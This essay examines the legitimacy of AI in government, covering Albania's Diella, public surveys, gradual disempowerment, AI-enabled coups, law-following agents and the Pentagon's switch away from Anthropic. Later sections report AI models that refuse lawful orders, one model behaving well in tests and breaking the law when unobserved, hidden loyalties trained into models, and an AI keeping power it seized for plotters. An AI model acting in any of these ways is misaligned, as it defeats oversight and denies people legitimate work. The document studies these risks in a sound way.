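He adapts an argument about rule by experts from the political philosopher David Estlund. If good results make a government legitimate, and some people know better than others how to get them, then those people should apparently be in charge. Estlund rejects this conclusion because a government needs to justify itself with reasons that the people under its power can understand, and superior knowledge doesn't supply them. Danaher puts algorithms in the place of the experts:

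1. Legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in them and to understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems limits how far people can do either.
3. Reliance on such systems is therefore a threat to legitimacy.

Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so a novel may sit beside a toaster. The workers know the company does this to save space and time, but none of them could find the toaster without the algorithm's directions. Danaher fears that governments will end up in the same position by adopting one useful system after another until nobody can follow how they make decisions.

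### Do citizens need to understand?

The obvious objection to the first premise is that citizens already live under decisions they don't understand. Central banks set interest rates with the help of models that few voters could follow, and hardly any taxpayer knows how the tax office picks returns to audit. If legitimacy requires understanding, much of government was illegitimate before anyone used AI.

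Danaher can accept part of this, since he thinks rule by experts has the same fault. He therefore isn't reassured that programmers may understand a system when the public can't. He thinks treating citizens as moral equals means letting them examine and challenge the factors a system uses, though they don't need every detail. In his view, a tax agency tells them too little if it says only that its system finds likely evaders. He also thinks an explanation that only trained specialists could follow is insufficient for political purposes.

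That last condition seems too strict. Central banks publish their reasoning, outside economists criticize it, newspapers report the disagreements and parliaments question the governor. Voters who can't read the models still benefit from independent experts who can. It would be easier to defend a weaker condition, that some people independent of the government must be able to understand and challenge the system, and everyone else must be able to hear them. Most central banks would meet this condition, but a secret fraud score would not.

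The second premise is a factual claim that holds for only some systems. Danaher gives three reasons why algorithms are hard to understand. Companies and agencies keep them secret, machine learning produces rules that no person wrote, and each new program is built on others written by different teams. Governments could reduce the secrecy, though he expects powerful interests to resist, but the other two causes are harder to change.

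But software can also help people understand decisions and take part in them. Denmark's tax office fills in the return and lets the taxpayer correct the figures. A language model can explain a benefit rule at midnight to someone who would have given up waiting on the phone. The British government's Consult tool makes it cheaper to ask the public, even if it reduces each carefully written letter to a mark under a theme. Danaher was writing mainly about data mining, and his second premise fits risk scores much better than these examples.

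Even if both premises hold, Danaher concludes only that legitimacy is under threat. He takes seriously the possibility that good results might make up for the loss. For example, algorithms can find tax evasion that an understaffed agency would miss, and the recovered money pays for public services. He also discusses Tal Zarsky's suggestion that automation protects minorities from officials' unconscious bias, and that some privileged people dislike automation because they expect officials to favour them. Danaher doesn't endorse this, since programmers can build in their own biases, but it is one of his reasons for not just blocking such systems. He would rather keep people involved, through anything from human review to closer integration of humans and machines. He doubts that any one of these would be enough, though a combination might be.

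*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) argues that opacity makes rule by algorithm illegitimate only when it leads to breaches of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. This is useful because anyone who criticises an opaque system then has to say which duty the government has breached. The paper adds that algorithms don't seem to have such duties in the relevant sense, so the usual standards apply to them with less force. That matters little for a benefits agency, which keeps its duties whatever software it buys.

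### Lazar on the duty to explain

Seth Lazar argues for a duty to explain decisions in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024). He argues that power must be used through proper procedures and by people with the authority to use it. In his view, reasonably competent members of the community must be able to tell whether both conditions hold, and they can do so only if the people with power can explain their decisions, including the computer systems they rely on.

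Officials owe this explanation to the whole political community, so they still owe it when the claimant doesn't care about it. They also owe it when the result is correct. Suppose a council secretly drew lots for parking permits and, by luck, every permit went to somebody who qualified. No applicant would have lost a permit through the lottery, but residents would have good reason to object to how the council used its power.

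The objection about experts is weaker against Lazar's standard than against Danaher's, because Lazar's doesn't require that everyone can follow the details. It is less clear how much an agency must explain when it uses a language model, since nobody can trace step by step how the model reaches its answers. The agency can explain why it chose the model, what instructions staff gave it and how it performed in tests. That explanation might satisfy a competent citizen if the model sorts letters, but probably not if it recommends taking a child from her parents.

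### Does American law already allow it?

In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr ask the narrower question of whether US law permits agencies to make decisions by machine learning. One worry is that doing so could break the rules on delegating power. Congress can give an agency power only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide it, and courts are suspicious when public power passes to private parties who may serve themselves. Coglianese and Lehr think machine learning can satisfy both concerns, because an algorithm needs a precise goal before it can run, officials set that goal, and the algorithm has no interests of its own. They see it as closer to a measuring instrument than to a contractor. They also think an agency can meet its duty to give reasons by disclosing the algorithm's purpose, data and test results.

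Their case is strongest for a risk score with a stated goal. To build one, officials have to decide, for example, whether wrongly refusing a claimant is as bad as wrongly paying one, or five times as bad. Caseworkers make that choice too, usually without telling anyone, so writing it down might even help citizens have a say. The case is weaker for a general chatbot told to "decide fairly", because its maker, which does have interests, trained it for thousands of purposes.

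Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, takes almost the opposite view. He argues that legal ideas such as intention and responsibility apply to legal persons, and that autonomous AI is not one and can't respond to a penalty. He concludes that its operations are neither legal nor illegal, and that states will be unable to control them. This might be true of a program that holds its own money and runs on a network nobody controls, which is close to one of Veitch's examples. But when a government agency uses AI, a court doesn't need to punish the model, because it can cancel the decision and order the agency to make it again. Veitch is more convincing when he warns that states are building AI into so much of their work that they will struggle to withdraw it.

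Even if Coglianese and Lehr are right about the law, a lawful procedure can lack legitimacy. For years, the highest Dutch administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule that ruined parents who received childcare benefits.

### A benefit system that is always right

Suppose a system decides every benefit claim correctly but can never give a reason. Someone who cares only about results would call it fully legitimate. On Danaher's mixed view, the loss of understanding counts against the system, but its accuracy might outweigh that loss. Lazar's view is the least favourable to the system, because it requires that citizens be able to tell that the agency is using its power properly.

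In practice nobody could know that the system was always right. Say experts check 3,000 random decisions and find no mistakes. A rule of thumb in statistics gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with this, at 95% confidence:

highest plausible error rate = 3 ÷ number of checks = 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%

Across 10 million claims, that would allow up to 10,000 wrong decisions. The experts have also checked only last year's claims under last year's law. Real agencies never have better evidence than this, so they need reasons for their decisions partly to find mistakes.

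Even if the system really is perfect, a woman whose claim it refuses can't tell whether her savings or her working hours disqualified her, so she doesn't know what to change. She also can't object to the rule. If she learned that she got nothing because she lives with her sister, she might agree that the system had applied the law correctly and then campaign to change the law. Reasons help citizens have a say in the law, and accuracy can't replace them in that role. American law might reject the system too, at least for stopping payments. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the Supreme Court held that a state must tell people its reasons and give them a hearing before it ends their welfare.

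If the only alternative were an office that wrongly refused one claimant in ten, many claimants would prefer a more accurate system that gave no reasons, with some justification. An agency could avoid some of the conflict between accuracy and explanation by letting the system approve claims and having officials decide the rest and give reasons, since few people demand an explanation when their claim is approved.

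### A minister who signs everything

Suppose an elected minister signs every order that a language model drafts, without reading any of them. The orders work well and, unlike the benefit system, the model gives clear reasons for them. The problem is that the minister, who has the authority to decide, isn't making the decisions.

Ministers have long signed papers they hadn't read. British courts have accepted since the *Carltona* case of 1943 that civil servants can decide in a minister's name. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 1936, in a dispute about fees at the Kansas City stockyards, that "the one who decides must hear", which meant that the agriculture secretary had to consider the evidence himself. But when the dispute came back in 1941, the court held that judges should not probe how he had reached his decision. An American cabinet secretary who signs without reading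 might therefore break the rule with little risk that a court would find out.

Relying on civil servants is different because the minister can ask them why they chose one option over another, they can warn her about something she hasn't thought of, and she or someone under her can discipline them. If a member of parliament asks why an order exempts farms, a minister who worked with her officials can give the reason or find the person who knows it. A minister who signed the model's draft can only repeat the reasons in the draft, which were never her own. Coglianese and Lehr's defence doesn't help her, because it relies on officials choosing the goal.

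If she set the aims, read the passages that involved a real choice and sent some drafts back, the orders might be much the same, but she could defend them as her own and voters could judge her for them.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced an AI minister called Diella. It had started that January as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's online services portal. Rama said it would oversee all public procurement and make tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* reported that he planned to hand procurement decisions over to it gradually. The EU, which Albania hopes to join, had repeatedly raised concerns about corruption in the country's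 public procurement.

Diella is not legally a minister. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be natural persons, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). Diella was not among the 16 cabinet members the president approved on 15 September. Article 2 of the president's decree made Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister. The opposition objected to giving him this responsibility, according to Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama’s new cabinet and virtual minister*.

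Three days later the government showed parliament a video of Diella as a woman in traditional dress. The speech written for the avatar included the line "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." Opposition members banged on their desks and boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament. Fortune (2025) reported that the session lasted 25 minutes. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that Rama had got the opposition to debate an avatar instead of the programme.

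There is little sign that Diella has decided anything. In October 2025 DW found no evidence that it had a real decision-making role, and an IT specialist called it "just a chatbot". Euronews (2025) reported that the government had disclosed nothing about Diella's training data or code but had said that people would oversee it. According to Charter97 (2026), a German Council on Foreign Relations analysis that December credited Diella with more efficient and impartial procurement decisions, but still called Albania's compliance with EU procurement standards "problematic". The praise is hard to reconcile with IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which still described helping to evaluate tenders as something Diella would eventually do.

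The investigation in that title concerns AKSHI, the state agency that built Diella. Prosecutors accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. Alfapress' *New York Times* article reports a worry that programmers could make an AI minister ignore evidence of corruption. It quotes a Dr Hoxhaj, who understood the scepticism but noted that the government had not interfered in the investigation.

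People can bribe whoever writes a chatbot's instructions or the tender it uses to judge bids, even though they can't bribe the chatbot itself. If a tender requires 12 years' experience with one brand of software and only one firm has it, even an impartial system will pick that firm.

The agency was still under investigation when Diella's first year ended, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). A week later, Rama told the UN General Assembly that Albania had created Diella to make services more accessible and the state more accountable (Zëri's *Rama*, 2026). By mid-November, the government had used a video of Diella to present a new model of centralised procurement (24 Orë's *Më pak burokraci*). Rama had also announced a second assistant, Gjoni, to join Diella in the new system (24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*).

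An observer quoted by the Lowy Institute joked that politicians can "blame the bot" for unpopular decisions. The decree should make that harder for Rama, because it names him and voters can remove him. Diella has therefore done little so far to reduce citizens' say. But if it started choosing contractors, the secrecy about how it works would matter a great deal, because losing bidders would want to know why they lost.

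Andreas Schieder, the European Parliament's rapporteur on Albania, told Euronews that Diella "is about changing the perception of public administration". Descriptive legitimacy consists of perception, so a government can improve it without awarding contracts more fairly.

### What people say in surveys

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how the British public might react to AI in tax, welfare and bail. They analysed answers from 1,198 people, who each read one short description per area. Some descriptions said that officials do the work. Others said that AI does it and listed various benefits, and some of these added a paragraph about one risk. After each description, participants rated their trust in government and their sense that they were losing control over its decisions.

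| What participants read | Trust in government | Loss of control (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI does it, with benefits | 3.71 | about 4.50 |
| Benefits, but the state comes to depend on AI | below 3.21 | 5.43 |
| Benefits, but decisions are hard to challenge | below 3.21 | 5.36 |
| Benefits, but decisions are hard to understand | below 3.21 | 5.43 |

Reading praise for AI's efficiency raised participants' trust by half a point and also made them feel less in control. It halved the share who wanted more AI in government, to 23%, perhaps because the description already included as much AI as they wanted. Reading about the risks had much larger effects. When participants read about dependence, the share who scored above the midpoint for loss of control rose from 45% to 82%. In each of the three risk conditions, about two thirds or more wanted less AI.

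The wording of the questions may explain part of this. One of the two trust questions was whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", and participants had just read that AI makes it more efficient. One of the control questions included the phrase "anonymous forces", which fairly describes software. The comparison also seems uneven, because nobody read a paragraph about officials who are hard to understand or challenge. Such a paragraph might have reduced trust just as much. The experiment shows that people's views change a lot after one page of text, but it can't show that they would prefer officials to AI after reading the strongest criticisms of both.

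An earlier experiment by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) measured the three sources of legitimacy separately. They asked 572 people to judge decisions in the European Union by politicians alone, by AI alone or by both together. Participants thought politicians alone gave citizens the most say. On procedure and results, they rated politicians with AI about the same as politicians alone, and tended to see AI alone as illegitimate. Participants seem to object much more to AI replacing politicians than to AI helping them.

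Explanations can also affect trust. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) used two invented cases, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining the decision increased trust more than opening the algorithm to inspection did, though the effects varied between the cases. An agency that wants public approval might therefore write friendlier letters explaining its decisions and keep its code secret. If those explanations were false, people might trust the agency more despite having less reason to.

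For the same reason, approval can't settle whether a government has the right to decide in this way. People may approve because they don't know how a system works, and Wuttke and colleagues found that people can change their minds when they learn more. They may also approve of something that harms only others. Suppose 90% of voters like a fraud detection system that investigates only the remaining 10%. Its popularity gives those under investigation no reason to accept it. Disapproval doesn't settle the question either, since people can dislike a fair system because they have heard false stories about it.

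If legitimacy comes partly from citizens having a say, public opinion should still matter. But a survey records what people think after reading a paragraph, while a parliament can take evidence from people the system refused and repeal the law if it proves to be a mistake.

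## What happens when rulers need fewer people to govern

When a parliament repeals a law, little changes unless officials stop enforcing it. Rulers of every kind have needed many people to carry out their decisions and pay for them, and those people have sometimes got something in return. Several writers now argue that AI could end this arrangement.

| Step in the argument | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
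| Rulers need soldiers, officials and taxpayers | Historical |
| These people can refuse, bargain or leave | Historical |
| Rulers therefore give them some influence | Historical |
| AI will do much of their work | Forecast |
| Their influence will therefore fall | Forecast |

The conclusion also holds only if nothing else, such as the vote, would protect people's influence once rulers no longer needed their work. The table leaves out this assumption.

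### War, taxes and bargaining

In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), the sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European states grew mainly because their rulers prepared for war. A king who wanted an army had to get money, food and recruits from reluctant subjects. He could use force, but garrisons were expensive and a revolt could cost more than the tax brought in. Rulers therefore often bargained, conceding parliaments, courts and eventually pensions and the vote.

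Charles I of England, for example, governed without Parliament for eleven years. In 1640 he needed an army to fight the Scots and couldn't pay for it, so he had to call Parliament again. Within about a year its members had made him agree to summon Parliament at least every three years and had outlawed taxes he had raised without their consent.

Tilly did not think being needed always brought people rights. Russia had few rich towns to tax, so the tsars raised armies by giving landlords control over the peasants, and a law code of 1649 bound peasants to the land permanently. The tsar needed his serfs as much as Charles needed his taxpayers, but serfs could do little except run away or revolt. His need for them gave him a reason to coerce them. A state that can fight without conscripts has less reason to conscript anyone, so needing fewer people could also make some of them freer.

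The end of the US draft was a partial test of what happens when states need fewer soldiers. In 1971, during the Vietnam War, the United States lowered the voting age to 18 after campaigners argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote. The draft ended in 1973, and 18-year-olds kept the vote. That counts against the idea that people lose their rights as soon as the state stops needing them. But the government still needed them as workers and taxpayers, while the forecasts are about a state that needs them for hardly anything.

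### When soldiers and officials refuse

On 19 August 1991 eight senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB security service, announced that they had taken power. They held President Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, defied them from its parliament building, and thousands of people gathered outside to protect it. The plotters planned for Alpha, a KGB special unit, to storm the building on the second night. Alpha's officers refused, other commanders held their troops back, and the coup collapsed the next day.

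Officers later disagreed about who refused first and whether the plotters ever gave a final order, and all of them had good reason to say they had resisted. Alpha had not refused that January, when it helped to storm the television tower in Vilnius in an operation that left 14 civilians dead.

A single refusal rarely stops a government from using force. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Army against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities arrested him and found other officers, and in June the army killed hundreds of people, possibly many more.

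Suppose a plan needs n commanders and each has a probability p of obeying. If they decide independently:

chance that they all obey = pⁿ

If ten commanders are each 90% likely to obey an order, the chance that all of them obey is about 35%. If AI cuts the number of commanders to two, the chance rises to 81%. These figures assume that commanders decide independently, but real commanders watch each other, so one refusal can set off more. Ten drone squadrons running the same AI model would probably all obey or all refuse.

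Rulers can need officials as much as soldiers. In March 1920 right-wing troops took Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Many civil servants would not work for him, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike stopped the city. He gave up within five days. Language models already do a good deal of desk work, so AI may be able to replace officials well before it can replace soldiers. But refusal had also helped Kapp at the start, when army leaders declined to defend the elected government against his troops.

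### The comparison with oil states

States that live on oil are the closest thing to states that don't need their people's work. Political scientists call them *rentier states* because their money comes from a resource instead of from taxing citizens. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic. An oil-rich government can keep taxes low, buy support and pay for a large security force.

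Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that such comparisons can't show that oil was the cause. Saudi Arabia was an absolute monarchy before anyone found oil there, so comparing it with Denmark reveals little about what oil did. They followed each country over time, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, to see whether it became less democratic as its income from oil and minerals grew. Generally it did not, and in some of their tests resources seemed to help democracy.

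Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that this long view leaves out a change in the 1970s. Foreign companies had kept much of the profit from oil until many governments took over the industry in that decade. Andersen and Ross found that oil has since made dictatorships less likely to become democracies. This seems the most defensible version of the claim. There is much less evidence that oil destroys established democracies, and a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti found that countries already fairly democratic when they discovered oil avoided the harm.

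Oil-rich dictators also differ a lot in how they treat their people. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences largely to the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan faced a serious rebellion in the 1970s, which gave him a strong reason to win people over. His subjects had some influence because they could endanger him, even though he hardly needed their taxes.

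AI might reduce rulers' dependence on people more than oil wealth has, since rulers of oil states still need people to guard the palace and run the ministries. If AI did that work and AI surveillance made revolt hopeless, an oil-rich sultan might have no reason to build clinics.

### Losing control without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their governments even if nobody tried to seize power. It claims that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they can't run without human work and thought. In the paper's scenario, companies and ministries replace people with AI for ordinary reasons, such as cost or fear of falling behind a rival. As tax revenue shifts from wages to AI profits, governments gain less from keeping their citizens healthy and educated. AI also takes over police work and drafts laws,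 which may become too complicated for people to understand. Elections continue, but they change less and less. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked.

A hypothetical strike roughly illustrates how workers' bargaining power might fall. Suppose a government raises $1,000 billion a year, of which $600 billion comes from taxes on wages. A strike that cuts the year's wages by a tenth costs it $60 billion, or 6% of its revenue. If AI companies later pay most of the tax and wages bring in only $50 billion of the same total, the same strike costs it $5 billion, or 0.5%.

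Kulveit and colleagues think that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would only move the problem. Citizens who used to fund the state would now live on its payments, and the state could threaten to withhold them.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a state that needs its voters less will ignore them. Retired people mostly don't work or fight, yet Britain has raised its basic state pension by at least 2.5% every year since 2011, and one likely reason is that pensioners vote in large numbers. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Britain still needs its workers, who expect to retire themselves. Nobody has seen how much influence voters keep when the state needs almost nobody's work.

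### The "intelligence curse"

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) focuses more on what the people in charge would want. In their account, governments build schools and companies pay good salaries largely because productive people bring in taxes and profits. Once AI does the work more cheaply, they argue, spending on data centres earns a return that spending on schools no longer does. Governments and companies then cut what they spend on people, who no longer have the wages or bargaining power to object. Humans probably still run things, at least for a while, but only a very small number of them.

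Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun if governments shifted towards relying on AI companies for revenue as some now rely on oil. Oil supplies about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue.

Norway is on that list but is one of the best governed countries in the world, which is awkward for the argument. *The Intelligence Curse* credits the strong democratic institutions Norway had before it found oil, and contrasts it with the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One reader objected that the two countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove this.

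It is doubtful that governments would stop spending on people just because the spending brought no return. Elected governments already pay for the care of people who will never repay it, and if most voters lost their jobs, they would still hold most of the votes. Drago and Laine partly agree, since they think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse. Their argument is much stronger for dictatorships, where the poor can't vote out a ruler who closes the schools.

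### Seizing power with few accomplices

Coup plotters have always needed many people's cooperation. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could remove that need. A head of government could fill the army and civil service with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone at an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into a model that the armed forces later buy. Or a few people could have sole use of an AI far better than anyone else's and use it to plan the coup, break into computer systems and design weapons.

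A company could plausibly have sole use of a powerful AI model, because companies use their best models themselves before selling them. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that a company could build up great power this way without anyone outside noticing, and that this could disrupt democratic institutions.

The biggest difficulty for coup plotters who use AI may be having to trust it. A reader of *AI-Enabled Coups* pointed out that plotters who use AI to avoid relying on people can't easily rely on people to control it. If the AI had goals of its own, it might keep the power it had won for them. This risk could deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one might go ahead, and everyone else could end up worse off than under an ordinary dictator.

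Not everyone who takes such scenarios seriously thinks they are likely. The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes how AI could concentrate the economy and break democratic institutions, but he calls this a "tail risk", meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome (Carvalho, 2025, *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*). He thinks AI might instead bring abundance and "unprecedented human freedom".

### Would institutions hold?

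People's influence also rests on courts and property. A family with shares in AI companies would have an income without working, and a court could stop the government from taking the shares. But many people own few or no shares, and a court has no police force of its own. If software carries out the government's decisions, a ruling against the government takes effect only if somebody makes the software follow it.

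Another objection is that this would take a long time. *AI as Normal Technology* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that where mistakes are dangerous, organisations adopt AI decades after it becomes technically possible. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that advanced AI will transform society, but expect the speed of "human and organizational change" to limit how fast this happens. They see institutions as an important source of stability that also needs serious reform. If they are right, parliaments have time to write rules before officials and soldiers become unnecessary.

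Kulveit and colleagues would reply that competition shortens the delay, because a state that keeps people in its army and ministries may fall behind one that doesn't. The American military's rapid adoption of Maven gives this some support, although Maven's users are still people. Slow adoption is also only a partial answer to a theory of gradual change, because people could still lose their influence over 40 years. And a coup doesn't require the whole of society to adopt AI, since adoption by the army or one company might be enough.

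AI also needs people to own it, run it and keep its power stations working, and they can refuse too. Anthropic refused when the Pentagon asked for looser terms, though a rival signed within hours. But a ruler can buy the loyalty of a small group more easily. If he has $1 billion a year to spend on loyalty and needs 100,000 soldiers and officials, he can pay each of them $10,000. If he needs only 100 engineers and executives, he can pay each of them $10 million. In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that this is why rulers with few essential supporters tend to reward them privately, while those who need millions find it cheaper to provide things everyone can use, such as roads.

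### Should government AI refuse unlawful orders?

If AI takes over the work of people who could refuse orders, designers could try to make the AI able to refuse too. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose that AI agents in government and other high-stakes settings refuse to break important laws, such as core constitutional and criminal law, whoever gives the order. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which would break the law whenever their boss stood to gain and was unlikely to get caught.

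In one example, a prisoner will lose his sight unless he takes a medicine every day. To punish him for rudeness, the warden forges a doctor's note telling the pharmacist to stop supplying it. American law lets the prisoner sue a human warden, and the state will usually pay the damages. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, he could not sue it, because it is not a "person" under the relevant law. He also could not sue the staff it had deceived or, in some states, the state itself. A human warden also has to fear prison or disgrace, which an AI agent does not. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that few of the scholars present disputed that lawsuits would deter government AI less than they deter officials.

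Under the proposal, the law would bar AI agents from sensitive government jobs unless tests had shown that they reliably follow the law. Courts could also cancel orders issued by agents that don't reliably follow it. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want the government to check that an agent follows the law before giving it any power. But Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, doubts that developers can build agents that will keep obeying the law, and warns that an agent might comply during tests and break the law when nobody is watching.

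#### Who decides what is lawful?

Suppose Congress has funded flood grants and the president orders the agency to stop paying them. The government's lawyers say the order is lawful. A district judge disagrees and tells the agency to resume payments, and the government appeals. On Friday, the AI agent that sends the payments must either send them or withhold them.

If the agent follows the president's lawyers, it is no check on the president. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that if it relies on its own reading of the law, it might reach eccentric conclusions and act on them across the whole government. The agent could instead predict what the courts would decide, but some rules that bind a president, such as those on secret intelligence work, rarely come before a judge. O'Keefe and colleagues also leave open whether such a requirement would intrude on the president's power to interpret the law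 for the executive branch.

The simplest answer in the flood case is for the agent to obey the judge's order unless a higher court suspends it, as an official should today. But that could let one judge redirect every agent in the government overnight. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to a panel of district judges picked at random from around the country.

Where no court has ruled, the agent could refuse only orders that are plainly criminal. American military law similarly requires soldiers to presume that an order is lawful unless it is "patently illegal". This rule would cover the forged doctor's note, if the agent knew it was forged. It might not have covered the orders of the August 1991 plotters, who announced that Gorbachev was too ill to govern and that his vice-president was taking over under the constitution. An agent that believed the announcement would have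 seen a lawful government giving orders in an emergency.

A cautious agent would also refuse a good many lawful orders. Say officials give an agent 10,000 orders, of which 100 are unlawful. It refuses 95% of the unlawful orders and, by mistake, 2% of the lawful ones:

- unlawful orders refused: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- lawful orders refused: 9,900 × 0.02 = 198

About two thirds of its refusals would be mistakes, and each mistake could delay a payment or a rescue. Someone other than the person who gave the order has to review the refusals quickly.

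#### When a company's model refuses an elected government

A model's refusal can also keep voters from getting what they chose. Suppose a new government wins an election on a promise to abolish a benefit and passes a law to do it. If the model still follows the old law, it will refuse to stop the payments. The legislature can require the supplier to update the model, but the government may have to wait for the update.

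Requiring an AI agent to follow the law is easier to defend than imposing a company's own restrictions, because an elected legislature made the laws and can change them. But the company still trains the model, and many laws are vague. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether the agent should follow a law's exact words or its purpose. Judges disagree about this in public and give their reasons, whereas a company might settle it for a whole government during training, without voters knowing. An agent that applied every law literally could also enforce some more strictly than legislators intended.

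The government could publish the tests a model has to pass and send a record of every refusal to a court or a parliamentary committee. When a model refuses a task, a named official could do it by hand and answer for it. An elected government could still carry out its programme, and an official asked to do something criminal could still refuse. A ruler who wanted to avoid these checks would try to replace the model with a more obedient one, so the body that approves models would have to be one the ruler couldn't dismiss.

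## How governments can use AI and keep the ability to stop

A government could avoid most of the dangers of AI by refusing to use it, but claimants would then wait longer for decisions, and tax inspectors would miss evasion that software can find. Vaintrob (2025) argues in *The AI Adoption Gap* that a government that falls far behind companies in using AI may also lose the ability to oversee them.

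### The cost of holding back

Vaintrob wrote that the US federal government had old computers, slow procedures for buying software and too few technical staff. Officials who tried something new risked blame if it failed and gained little if it worked. Companies that used AI well earned money and experience that would help them with the next models, so Vaintrob expected the gap in AI use between companies and the government to widen.

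Suppose a regulator has ten people to check a company's safety tests before it releases a new AI model. If each reads 200 pages a day, they can read 20,000 pages in two working weeks. If the company uses AI to run ten times as many tests and produces 200,000 pages of results, reading them all would take 20 weeks. The regulator could delay the release, read a tenth of the results or trust the company's summary. It could also use its own AI tool, preferably built on a different company's model, to search every page for signs of trouble.

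Holding back now could also lead to a rush later. After an attack, or when a new president demands faster results, an agency might buy in weeks a system it should have tested for a year. By then it might have fewer suppliers to choose from and still have nobody who could judge their products. For example, the hastily built program that picked out contracts to cancel at the Department of Veterans Affairs gave the model only the beginning of each long contract. But Vaintrob offers little evidence that gradual adoption is safer in general. The US tax agency gradually came to depend on a 1960s computer file that it still can't get rid of.

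One reader objected that using more AI would make officials less willing to regulate it, because any restriction would disrupt their own work. The reader also thought that governments lack the will to regulate AI more than they lack the skill. Supporters of adoption reply that a government with no expertise, or with only one supplier, is even easier to influence. In a case that gives the objection a little support, a European regulator let the European Commission continue unlawful data transfers to Microsoft for up to nine months, partly because the Commission needed the software.

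The two views overlap. Vaintrob lists weaker oversight of AI companies among the risks of adoption, and the critic welcomed the proposal to test models before agencies use them in high-stakes work. The critic objects to dependence, but the case for adoption requires only reliance. A regulator that used AI to search test results every day could still change models within a week if it had prepared to do so.

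### What it cost the Pentagon to change supplier

The Pentagon had not prepared to replace Anthropic's AI tools. In February 2026, people familiar with its dispute with the company thought the military might need three months or longer to get an equally powerful tool back on its classified networks, according to Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026). The change took about seven months. 정 (2026) reported in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* that the department missed its end-of-August target because Claude was built into several of its systems.

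In Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), the contractor Joe Saunders spoke of "a substantial cost" and "a loss of productivity" but put no figure on either. According to one source, Palantir had to rebuild parts of its Maven system. Developers stood to lose the agents they had built to search large amounts of data, and defence contractors had to report how much they relied on Anthropic's products.

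The department got some benefits in return. Vincent reported that Emil Michael, its head of research, said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. But Michael had led the fight against Anthropic, and in March an IT contractor had complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question, though later versions may have improved.

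When the dispute began, the Pentagon already used ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, but only for unclassified work. An official admitted to Axios that Anthropic's rivals were "just behind" in specialised government applications. They could not take over Claude's classified work until they had security approval and connections to the right systems. The department has since added suppliers for everyday work too, with ChatGPT and Grok joining Gemini on its AI portal, GenAI.mil, at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

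### Contracts and second suppliers

An exit clause protects an agency against a supplier that raises its prices or wants to leave. It can require six months' notice, access to the current version of the model during that time, and help moving to a replacement. Agencies can easily make the terms for returning data too narrow. A benefits office needs back its claimants' records, but also the instructions its staff wrote for the model, their corrections to the model's answers, and a log of past decisions in case of appeals.

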